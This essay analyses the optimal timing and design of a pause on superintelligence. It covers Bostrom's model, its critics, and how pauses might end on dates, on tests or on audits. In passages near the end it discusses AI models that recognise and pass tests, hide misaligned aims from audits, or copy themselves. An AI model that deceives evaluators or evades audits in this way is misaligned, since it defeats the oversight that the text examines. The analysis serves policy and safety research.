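Even governments that could hold a pause for as long as they liked would have to decide when to end it. While they wait, people die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and the world stays exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. At some point, the benefits of another year of safety research no longer outweigh these harms. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate when.

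He thinks humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence is like a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, and he rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. A better surgeon might become available next year, but the disease could kill the patient first.

Under most of his assumptions, the best wait is a few years at most. This is much shorter than the delays many advocates of pausing want, largely because of whose interests he counts.

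### Deaths while waiting against a safer launch

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. He gives no weight to future generations, who might never exist, and leaves an analysis that includes them for later work.

He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

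The simplest choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. With a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit is that high mainly because the lifespan is so long. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, the limit would be 33%.

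In the version with timing, governments can also launch later. Each year of waiting carries a 2.5% chance of death, while safety research cuts the remaining risk from AI by a fixed percentage. The table gives the best waiting time for some cases.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
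| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The paper's figure of 14.3 years is a typing error for 31.4. A reader found the error by recomputing the table, and the paper's formula also gives 31.4.

These waits end while superintelligence is still dangerous. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people wait 9.4 years and then launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another year would cut that chance by less than two percentage points, while 2.5% of the people still alive would die during that year.

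### When to stop waiting

A simplified version of the model, which is not in the paper, makes the logic easier to see. Suppose life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count. The best launch date is then the one that gives a person now alive the highest chance of reaching a safe launch:

chance of reaching a safe launch = e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *P*₀e^(−*st*))

Here *t* is the wait in years, *m* is the yearly background risk of dying, *P*₀ is the starting risk from AI and *s* is the rate of safety progress. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. The best wait follows in four steps:

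1. Let *P* be the current risk from AI. Waiting slightly longer reduces it at the rate *sP*.
2. Waiting also costs lives at the rate *m*, but a death costs someone the long future only if the launch would have gone well. The cost is therefore *m*(1 − *P*).
3. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *sP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*). It stops being worthwhile when *P* falls to *m*/(*m* + *s*).
4. The risk reaches that level after ln(*P*₀(*m* + *s*)/*m*) ÷ *s* years. If it is already below that level, the best wait is zero.

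With a background risk of 2.5% a year and a starting AI risk of 50%, the results are:

| Rate of safety progress (*s*) | Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of reaching a safe launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 56% (already below) | 0 years | 50% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years | 94% |

It is worth waiting longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk from AI barely falls. If research is very fast, it removes most of the risk within two years. At moderate speeds, each year brings enough progress to justify waiting another, but removing most of the risk takes many years. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest worthwhile wait is only 9.3 years, which occurs when AI risk falls by about 8% a year.

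Oddly, this implies that people who think alignment is nearly hopeless should want to launch immediately if they accept the model's values and a starting risk of 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject those values and put the starting risk far above 50%.

In the model, the launch date eventually arrives as long as research keeps reducing the risk from AI. One commenter worried that the model could postpone a launch for ever. If it gives a wait of three years today, and next year's population also has 40 years left on average, it might give three years again. But when to stop waiting depends on the current risk, which will have fallen by then.

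### Safety progress that starts fast and slows down

A constant rate of progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom replaces it with several phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a system they could turn into superintelligence or release widely. Until then, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess at the design of the final one.

Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having that system and launching it. Researchers can now test the system itself and use it in their work, so he expects a "safety windfall". But they solve the easiest problems first, so progress slows through four phases. The first three columns below give his assumptions for one scenario. The last two come from the simplified formula, with a background risk of 2.5% a year.

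| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in AI risk | AI risk at the end, starting from 50% | Launch if AI risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% | 2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% | 8% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% | 33% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly | 55% |

After 1.3 years, the risk has nearly halved to 26%. In the next phase, the risk would take five years to fall by another six percentage points. Waiting made sense while progress was fast, but at the slower rate any risk below 33% is low enough to launch.

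The full multiphase model also gives 1.3 years. It adds some discounting of later years, a better quality of life after launch and mild risk aversion. The next table shows the best pause lengths in this model once the system is available, for starting risks as of today.

| System becomes available | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
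| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The pauses get shorter further down because safety research has already reduced the risk, by 5% a year, before the system exists. Many last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because that is when one phase ends and progress suddenly slows. Those times follow from the phase lengths Bostrom chose, and nobody has measured how long such phases would last.

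Bostrom then also lets people speed up Phase 1. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years and the risk today is 20% or 50%. The best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years before it would normally have arrived. If it would normally take 20 years, the launch comes 18.7 years early. Bostrom summarises this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The early launch disappears only at high risks. With a risk of 80% and a system five years away, people should still wait 2.2 years after it arrives.

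Davidson also believes that late pauses are more useful than early ones, but this claim is stronger. It means that slowing down before the final stage can do harm, and it rests on two doubtful assumptions. First, the model assumes that researchers get the same burst of progress whether they have prepared for 20 years or not at all, but the size of the burst probably depends on having tools and theories ready to try on the new system. Second, the model assumes that developers who have raced to the final stage can then stop for 1.3 years. Leads are only a few months, so a developer acting alone might not have that long.

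### How values change the answer

People who agree about the risks can still reach very different conclusions about how long to wait. The next table starts with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, then adds, one at a time, Bostrom's assumptions about what people value.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None |
| People value each later year 3% less than the one before | 29.1 years |
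| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None |
| Extra years matter less in a life that is already long | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes a distant future worth less, so people risk less to reach it. A better life after the launch makes that future worth more. With all the assumptions included, people wait 4.4 years and then launch at a risk of 48%, barely below the initial risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar sensitivity when it models how much existential risk a planner should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. The answer depends on the planner's risk aversion, measured by how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If this measure is above one, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth, but at one or below the planner accepts much more. Bostrom uses a measure of 0.26, which isn't directly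 comparable because it comes from studies of how people value longer lives rather than higher consumption. In his model too, though, a planner with stronger risk aversion would wait longer.

The background death rate matters just as much. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5% a year is too high and uses 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies nearly the same rate. His 2.5% comes from dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average, which treats everyone as equally likely to die this year, whatever their age. Most people now alive are fairly young, and their death rate will rise as they age. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is therefore much more accurate, but its advantage over 2.5% shrinks over several decades.

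Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would use an even lower rate. On that view, individual deaths are tragic but don't end the human future, so the only risk in waiting is that something other than AI destroys civilisation. Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1% a year. The table applies the simplified formula to all three rates, again with a starting AI risk of 50%.

| Yearly cost of waiting | AI risk falls 2% a year (*s* = 0.02) | AI risk falls 18% a year (*s* = 0.2) | AI risk falls 86% a year (*s* = 2) |
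|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (death, at the higher rate) | 0 years | 7.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.75% (death, at today's rate) | 30 years | 13 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.1% (extinction only) | 118 years | 23 years | 3.5 years |

In the first column, the best wait ranges from zero to 118 years for people who agree about AI but have different values. Nearly everyone now alive would die before a launch 118 years away. The 30 years in the second row is somewhat too long because it ignores ageing. If safety research is very fast, all three rates give a wait of between two and four years, so people with opposing values could agree on a pause of about that length.

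The longest possible wait is also inversely proportional to the background risk. At 0.1% a year it is about 232 years, compared with 9.3 years at 2.5%. This is consistent with Bostrom's 2003 argument that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they reduced existential risk.

Even if only extinction counts, delay is not always better. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could also protect humanity from other dangers, such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Delay therefore tends to reduce the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the other dangers combined, and to increase it otherwise. If the other dangers were 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the 118 years in the table would fall to about 20.

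### Objections to counting only people now alive

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Bostrom's calculation, which is based on years of life and their quality, leaves out much of what living people care about. He writes that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He also expects people to quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up AI.

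Bostrom answers that he treats the person-affecting view as only one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each have some influence. He thinks it is worth working out what each would recommend. Concern for children does favour a longer wait, but people also love their parents, who have less time. He accepts that others may misuse the paper.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was much harsher, calling the view "deeply sociopathic". If earlier generations had reasoned this way, he argued, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on current services than on storing nuclear waste safely or preventing climate change. Habryka agreed that people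 care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this was very different from not caring whether future generations exist at all.

Habryka's distinction matters because even a modest concern for the future changes the results greatly. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. Every waiting time in the basic table grew by at least four years, and many grew by 10 to 20. The short waits therefore depend on giving future generations no weight, which few people would defend.

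The same commenter also pointed out that, in the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what would be acceptable. He added that people may object to the second option because its results are so unequal.

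Some objections concern facts more than ethics. One reader asked why Bostrom gives no probability that ordinary medical progress will extend lives without superintelligence. He thinks progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but he does calculate how a breakthrough would change the best pause. For a system available now with a 50% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine lowered the death rate to what it would be after a successful launch. At a 99% risk, the pause would be 26 years.

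Other readers suggested freezing people's bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later. Carlsmith points out that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the risk of dying while waiting, and he thinks the true chance is well below that.

The model also leaves out fates worse than death. One commenter feared that a small group might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Safety research might do little to prevent that, since the AI would be working as its owners intended. A pause would help only if governments used it to stop anyone from gaining so much power.

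### What a year of delay has to achieve

It is also possible to ask how much safer a single year must make AI to be worth its cost. Ryan Greenblatt, who defended a two-year pause in his debate with Barnett, estimates that a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of an AI takeover by about a fortieth. He counts only people now alive and makes three assumptions:

- A year of delay is as bad as the death of 0.5% of humanity.
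- The chance of a takeover by misaligned AI is 30%.
- A takeover would be as bad as the death of three-fifths of humanity. He guesses that half would die on average, and that some survivors would be much worse off than they are now.

The expected harm from a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.6, equivalent to the death of 18% of humanity. Dividing 0.5% by 18% gives about one thirty-sixth, which Greenblatt rounds to a fortieth. Cutting a 30% risk by a fortieth would lower it by only three-quarters of a percentage point.

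| Cost of a year's delay | Chance of takeover | Cut in takeover risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 30% | 1/36 |
| 0.75% | 30% | 1/24 |
| 2.5% | 30% | 1/7 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 1/12 |

On Greenblatt's figures, a two-year pause has to cut takeover risk by about a twentieth to be worthwhile, and he expects his to cut it by at least a third. At the higher death rate of 2.5%, the pause would need to cut the risk by 28%, so it would still be worthwhile, though only just. The case for a short, late pause therefore survives a good deal of disagreement about the harm done by waiting. It is much more sensitive to how much the pause reduces the risk, since a pause that cut it by only a twentieth would barely break even on his own assumptions.

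Carlsmith reaches a similar break-even point by different reasoning. He argues that if safe superintelligence would remove the background risks entirely, a year of delay has to lower AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, and the higher one to someone concerned with the lives of people now alive. He thinks research could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. Each additional year has to meet the standard separately, so a ten-year pause could be better than no pause but worse than a three-year one.

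### How a pause could do harm

All these calculations assume that people can simply choose a launch date. In practice they would need laws, inspectors and treaties, and Bostrom lists many ways in which an attempt to pause could make things worse. Some of them have come up already, such as an overhang, secret projects, a pause that comes too early and a temporary ban that becomes permanent. His other concerns include:

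- **Empty rules.** Companies might spend their time on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers, while useful applications arrive later.
- **Military AI.** If the rules exempt national security, work could move from companies to armed forces. It might become more secretive and more focused on weapons, and whoever controlled it could find it easier to stage a coup.
- **Political backlash.** AI companies might unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside. Some campaigners could turn to violence, and the issue might become too polarised for careful policy.
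- **Economic decline.** A pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they have.
- **Excessive control.** Governments might build a powerful system of surveillance to enforce the pause and then use it for other purposes.
- **Longer exposure to weaker AI.** People would have to live for longer with the dangers of existing systems, without the help of better ones.

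He admits that a failed campaign could also do some good, for example by attracting money for safety research as an alternative to pausing. One commenter replied that much of the list describes pauses that fail, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is a reasonable defence of a successful pause, but governments have to consider how likely their pause is to fail.

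The simplified formula gives a rough idea of how risky a pause can be and still be worthwhile. With a background risk of 2.5% a year, a starting AI risk of 50% and safety progress of 0.2, waiting 7.5 years raises the chance of reaching a safe launch from 50% to 74%. The wait would be worthwhile even if the pause itself had a 30% chance of causing disaster. But if the starting risk is 20%, the best wait is 2.9 years and raises the chance only from 80% to 82.6%, so a 4% chance of disaster from the pause would make it a mistake. For anyone who shares Bostrom's values and thinks the risk from AI is fairly low, the side effects of a pause matter more than its exact length.

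He thinks the danger of a pause depends on who pauses. He finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A single government could hold a pause for longer, but with a greater risk of bad rules, military projects and a ban that outlasts its purpose. An international ban could avoid exemptions for national armies, but if tightly enforced it would leave nowhere for AI development to continue, so it might never end. He is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the main data centres are idle.

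His preferred pauses are therefore also the shortest. They fit his waiting times of a few months or years, but would do little for a research programme that needs a decade.

### Carlsmith's case for being able to stop

Carlsmith shares many of these worries and still wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down. He argues that opponents who admit humanity might need a slowdown to survive effectively have no plan for that case except to die. Building the ability to stop doesn't commit anyone to using it, and evidence about the danger may improve. A government that waits for clear evidence before building inspection tools could easily be too late.

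Carlsmith also thinks cooperation may be easier than people assume. Many treat the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but he gives an example with different incentives. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

If its rival is racing, the first country has good reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may far outweigh the benefit of winning. In that case, each country wants to go slowly as long as it expects the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a hare if they expect to be abandoned. Being able to verify a slowdown is especially valuable in such a game because it gives each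 side a reason to trust the other. Verification would not help if one government thought the danger was imaginary, since that government would race anyway.

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both regulation within a single country and an international slowdown, but he is more hopeful about the former. Governments already refuse to let companies fly new aircraft or open nuclear plants until an independent regulator is satisfied, and he thinks a technology that might kill everyone deserves at least as much scrutiny. The regulator would not need to build or control any AI itself.

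An international slowdown worries Carlsmith much more, mainly because it could concentrate power. Countries might have to merge their AI projects, or one country might use AI to gain military supremacy and impose the rules on everyone else. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks some safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. He accepts that the trade-off could sometimes count against a slowdown even while AI still poses a serious risk.

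He nevertheless expects that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would delay superintelligence by several years, especially if it cared about future generations. He disagrees with advocates who would give up alignment research to campaign for a ban, because the research could matter with or without one. He also criticises those who want a pause to continue until safety is close to proven, since other existential risks accumulate in the meantime. The simplified formula supports this point. Even if only extinction counts, waiting stops being worthwhile once AI risk is down to about 5%, assuming that risk falls by 2% a year.

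## What changes when a pause ends on evidence instead of on a date?

Carlsmith and Bostrom would both stop waiting once the risk from AI had fallen far enough, but nobody can measure that risk directly. A government that wanted to end a pause at a risk of 5% would have to rely on technical tests, or on the judgement of scientists and voters. It could avoid having to estimate the risk by setting an end date in advance. The pause might also collapse before the government decided to end it. Researchers should plan differently for each of these endings, even if they expect the pause to last the same number of years in each case.

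### Which research each ending favours

A fixed end date favours work that can finish in time. If a pause will last two years, a project that needs eighteen months is a much better bet than one that needs thirty. Measuring the danger matters less with a fixed date, because developers will resume on that day whatever the measurements show. But an alarming result might still persuade a government to extend the pause. Preparing a longer agreement also becomes more valuable, and Larsen and Dean would use the year gained from their cap on research to do that.

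Ending a pause when systems pass a technical test, instead of on a set date, most increases the value of research on measuring safety, such as harder evaluations, audits that find hidden flaws, and tools for inspecting a model's internals. Faster research then shortens the pause, which it can't do when the end date is fixed, so companies that want to resume have a reason to fund it. The AI Futures Project suggests that a limit on risk would even encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because each company's assessed risk would fall.

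But companies would fund whatever helps them pass the test, and a model trained on similar questions might score better without being any safer. The pause could also end before slower research finishes. If auditors approved the next step after three years, developers would resume long before a ten-year mathematical programme was complete. That would do little harm if the auditors were right, but if they were wrong, the finished theory might have revealed their mistake.

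If a pause ends on the judgement of scientists or the public, as the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, work that outsiders can check becomes more valuable. Proofs, published data and results that rival laboratories can reproduce would count for more than a private demonstration. Technical progress can shorten such a pause only to a limited extent. Suppose scientists would take five years on average to agree that superintelligence was safe, and the public would independently take five years on average to accept it, with the chance of each staying constant over time until it happened. Meeting both conditions would take 7.5 years on average. If researchers convinced the scientists twice as fast, the average would fall only to 5.8 years, because the public would take as long as before.

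Voters would also differ in how much risk they have reason to accept. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. An ageing country might therefore vote to end a pause sooner than a young one, although some grandparents would prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake.

A company that pauses alone has to assess its rivals as well as its models. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which the company moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody else stops. But he doubts that getting companies to promise a conditional pause is easier than getting them to pause. A conditional promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors will do, and they seldom act on such evidence.

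If a pause might collapse, work is more valuable when people can use its partial results at once. A new safeguard helps even if developers resume tomorrow, whereas an unfinished proof usually doesn't. Researchers who fear a collapse should publish as they go and make their methods easy for a hurried developer to apply. Work that helps maintain the agreement, such as better ways to inspect data centres, also becomes more valuable.

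### A race between research and collapse

Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that people can use a global pause either to research alignment or human intelligence enhancement, or to "fortify" the pause so that it lasts indefinitely.

Suppose completing one research programme would make it safe to resume AI development. The programme finishes at a yearly rate *r*, and the pause agreement collapses at a yearly rate *h*. Both rates are constant, the two events are independent, and the pause ends with whichever happens first.

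1. In any short period, the chance that research finishes is proportional to *r*, and the chance of collapse is proportional to *h*.
2. When the pause ends, research is therefore the cause with probability *r*/(*r* + *h*).
3. The pause ends at the combined rate *r* + *h*, so it lasts 1/(*r* + *h*) years on average.

If the rates of research success and collapse are both 0.1 per year, research has a 50% chance of succeeding before the pause collapses, and the average pause lasts 5 years. Either doubling the speed of research or halving the rate of collapse raises that chance to 67%. But faster research shortens the average pause to 3.3 years, while slower collapse lengthens it to 6.7. Someone who judged the two policies by the length of the pause would think that faster research had made things worse.

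The table compares this with a pause that ends after five years, or earlier if the agreement collapses. Finishing the research doesn't shorten the five-year pause.

| Rates | Chance that research wins, with no date | Average pause | Chance that research finishes within a five-year pause | Average pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.1, *h* = 0.1 | 50% | 5.0 years | 32% | 3.9 years |
| Research twice as fast | 67% | 3.3 years | 52% | 3.9 years |
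| Collapse half as likely per year | 67% | 6.7 years | 35% | 4.4 years |

When a pause ends on a fixed date, faster research is worth much more than a stronger agreement. Halving the agreement's rate of collapse adds less than four percentage points, because most of the extra time a stronger agreement provides would come after the deadline. Funders who expect this kind of pause should therefore spend more on research and less on preventing collapse, unless they can also get the date moved.

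Assuming constant rates overstates the chances of long programmes, because it allows them to finish on the first day. Suppose a programme needs at least three years of serial work before it has any chance of finishing. If the pause has no fixed end date, the programme's chance of finishing before the agreement collapses falls from 50% to 37%. Doubling the research rate after those three years raises the chance to 49%, but halving the rate of collapse raises it to 57%. For long-horizon research, a more durable agreement can therefore be worth more than faster work in the later stages.

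The race also assumes that the pause never ends by mistake. Suppose assessors wrongly declare AI safe at a rate of 0.1 a year, with *r* and *h* also at 0.1. Research then succeeds first only a third of the time, and the average pause is 3.3 years, the same as when research went twice as fast. A short pause could therefore mean that research succeeded quickly or that assessors made a mistake. If the research can never succeed and assessors make no mistakes, the pause lasts ten years on average and always ends in collapse.

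### Bostrom's model of safety tests

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a government that doesn't know how dangerous its AI is. The model keeps the four phases of slowing safety progress from his earlier calculation and adds tests:

1. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%.
2. Safety work gradually reduces the risk. Each time the risk has fallen by a fifth since the last test, the system takes another one.
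3. A system with risk *p* fails with probability *p* and passes with probability 1 − *p*.
4. After each result, the government updates its beliefs about the starting risk. It then launches if this has a higher expected value than waiting for more progress and more tests.

The tests are weak, because a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Their timing also depends on progress rather than dates, so they become rarer as research slows. If the system is available now and progress slows to 5% and later 2% a year, the tests happen after about 2 months, 7 months, 1.7 years, 6 years and 17 years.

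The next table, worked out from these rules, follows a system through its first three tests.

| Starting risk | Chance of passing all three | Risk after the third test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 91% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 66% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 95% | 5% | 49% |
| 99% | 4% | 51% |

Three passes would lower the government's average estimate of the risk to about 8.5%, compared with 26% without any test results. But about one in six systems that passed all three tests would have started with a risk of 50% or more. As Bostrom says, such tests can identify clearly terrible systems, but they can't easily distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

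The table below shows his results for eight scenarios. "Ordinary progress" is the yearly fall in risk both before the system exists and after the burst of progress that follows its arrival. The waits are averages in years (y) or months (m), counted from when the system becomes available.

| System available | Ordinary progress | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
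| Now | 5% | 1.4y | 1.7y | 2.7y | 4.9y | 7.3y | 8.6y | 8.9y |
| Now | 10% | 1.6y | 2.0y | 3.2y | 4.8y | 5.8y | 6.1y | 6.1y |
| In 5 years | 5% | 1.1y | 1.2y | 1.7y | 3.1y | 4.7y | 5.3y | 5.5y |
| In 5 years | 10% | 4.7m | 6.6m | 1.3y | 3.1y | 4.8y | 5.4y | 5.6y |
| In 10 years | 5% | 5.1m | 6.1m | 10.5m | 1.8y | 3.1y | 3.7y | 3.9y |
| In 10 years | 10% | 3.9m | 5.3m | 9.2m | 1.2y | 1.5y | 1.7y | 1.7y |
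| In 20 years | 5% | 3.9m | 5.3m | 9.2m | 1.1y | 1.3y | 1.3y | 1.3y |
| In 20 years | 10% | None | None | 1.9m | 3.4m | 4.5m | 5.2m | 5.4m |

The paper describes the percentages along the top as the risk when the system first exists. But its reported risks at launch are consistent with those percentages only if the percentages are the risk today, which safety work then reduces before the system arrives.

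No single date could produce these waits. In the top row, the government waits an average of 1.4 years to launch a system that began with a 1% chance of killing everyone, and 8.9 years to launch one that began at 99%. It follows the same rule in both cases and never learns which system it has. After 8.9 years, the system that began at 99% still has about a 38% chance of killing everyone. The government launches it anyway because progress has become very slow and people are dying while they wait.

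*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* measures how much the tests add by comparing this rule with the best fixed wait for a government that is equally uncertain but has no tests.

| System available | Ordinary progress | Average wait: no tests | Average wait: tests | Risk at launch: no tests | Risk at launch: tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5% | 3.90y | 5.05y | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
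| Now | 10% | 6.30y | 4.23y | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| In 5 years | 5% | 1.30y | 3.23y | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 1.50y | 3.03y | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| In 10 years | 5% | 1.30y | 2.05y | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| In 10 years | 10% | 1.30y | 1.09y | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| In 20 years | 5% | 1.30y | 0.93y | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| In 20 years | 10% | 0.30y | 0.25y | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

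Testing helps in every scenario, but it lengthens the average wait in four of them and shortens it in the other four. In the second row, it cuts the wait by two years and slightly raises the average risk at launch, because the government no longer holds back systems that keep passing. In the model, the years saved are worth more than the added risk. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. The model also leaves out the possibility that real tests might direct safety work to the right problems.

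The model is optimistic in treating each test as independent, because an AI that recognises tests could pass all of them for the same reason. If the second and third passes added no information, passing all three tests would leave the average risk at about 15% instead of 8.5%. Research into tests that fail in different ways could therefore be more useful than running the same test more often. The model also assumes that the government follows the results, and Bostrom calls it crucial that decision-makers are willing and able to do so.

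### Whether anyone can write the criteria

The anonymous AI company researcher who argued in 2023 for a later pause also proposed a rule for when to start and end one. For example, evaluators might test whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. The developer would pause once the model could do 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and could resume only after giving sufficient evidence that the danger would not arise.

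The researcher expected such a rule to win wider support than an immediate halt. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and a pause that starts later doesn't stop anything companies are already doing. But the rule is harder to explain to the public and easier to game.

The rule for starting this pause is far more precise than the rule for ending it. Evaluators only have to see a model do something dangerous to start the pause, but to end it they need evidence that a model won't do anything dangerous in situations they may not have thought of.

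A rough calculation shows how much evidence this could take. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is secretly working against its developers, and the government will let development resume only when that chance falls to 1%. The government then needs evidence about 25 times as likely to come from a loyal model as from a disloyal one. Suppose also that an audit never accuses a loyal model and catches a disloyal one 15% of the time, which is roughly the best rate that Anthropic's auditors achieved with their new interpretability tool. The government would then need 20 clean audits in a row. If audits caught half of disloyal models, five would be enough.

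Better detection could therefore shorten a pause considerably without making any model safer. But the calculation again assumes that the audits are independent. If a model can hide its aims from one kind of audit every time, more clean results from that kind of audit add no evidence that the model is safe.

Bostrom thinks that allowing AI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than banning it outright, but that governments could struggle to define sensible criteria precisely enough. Leicht complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice, and wants people to develop workable versions now so that politicians don't adopt a flawed one later. One participant in an online discussion pointed out that researchers don't have a full list of what an adequate safety regime would require.

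The criteria would be easier to write if they applied to one small step at a time. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky proposes ending a pause once it is clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then pausing again before going beyond that point. Evaluators would then only have to judge the next model, which would resemble those they had already studied. Karnofsky still thinks it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses. A ten-year research programme could finish under such a regime even if no single pause lasted more than two years.

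Criteria may also need to change during a pause. People can make existing models more capable by finding better ways to use them, so a model that was below the threshold when the pause began might exceed it a year later. The anonymous researcher suggested continuing to test the strongest models and withdrawing any that exceed the threshold. Developers can't withdraw a model once they have published its weights, so this approach would also require a ban on publishing weights.

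### The case against waiting for safety cases

The AI Futures Project has said that its best guess at the ideal system is a limit on risk enforced by outside assessors. Writing for the same group, Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that governments shouldn't start with that system. Under the approach Westover criticises, a company has to make a convincing safety case for a model before deploying it. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company stops development until it has dealt with their concerns.

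Westover's objections would apply even if auditors could always tell whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A company with poor security might never deploy a dangerous model but still have its algorithms stolen by people who would use them recklessly. A halt that begins only when danger is close might leave too little time to negotiate with other countries. A promise to stop later would also do less to persuade China than stopping now.

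One reply is to trigger the pause well before models become dangerous. The anonymous researcher suggested that a pause could begin when a model completed as few as ten of the evaluators' tasks. This would leave a larger margin for error and more time for diplomacy. It wouldn't stop theft, but governments could add a security requirement, which Amodei's proposals already include.

False passes are a more serious problem. According to Westover, nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on dangerously, but with the auditors' approval. Vague standards would also let officials favor one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

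Repeated applications would make false passes more likely. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each review. If the company can change its argument and try again, the system's chance of passing at least once is 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. In Bostrom's model, repeated tests help because every earlier failure still counts against the system. A real regulator would have to count failures the same way and be suspicious of a company that fixed only the fault an auditor had found.

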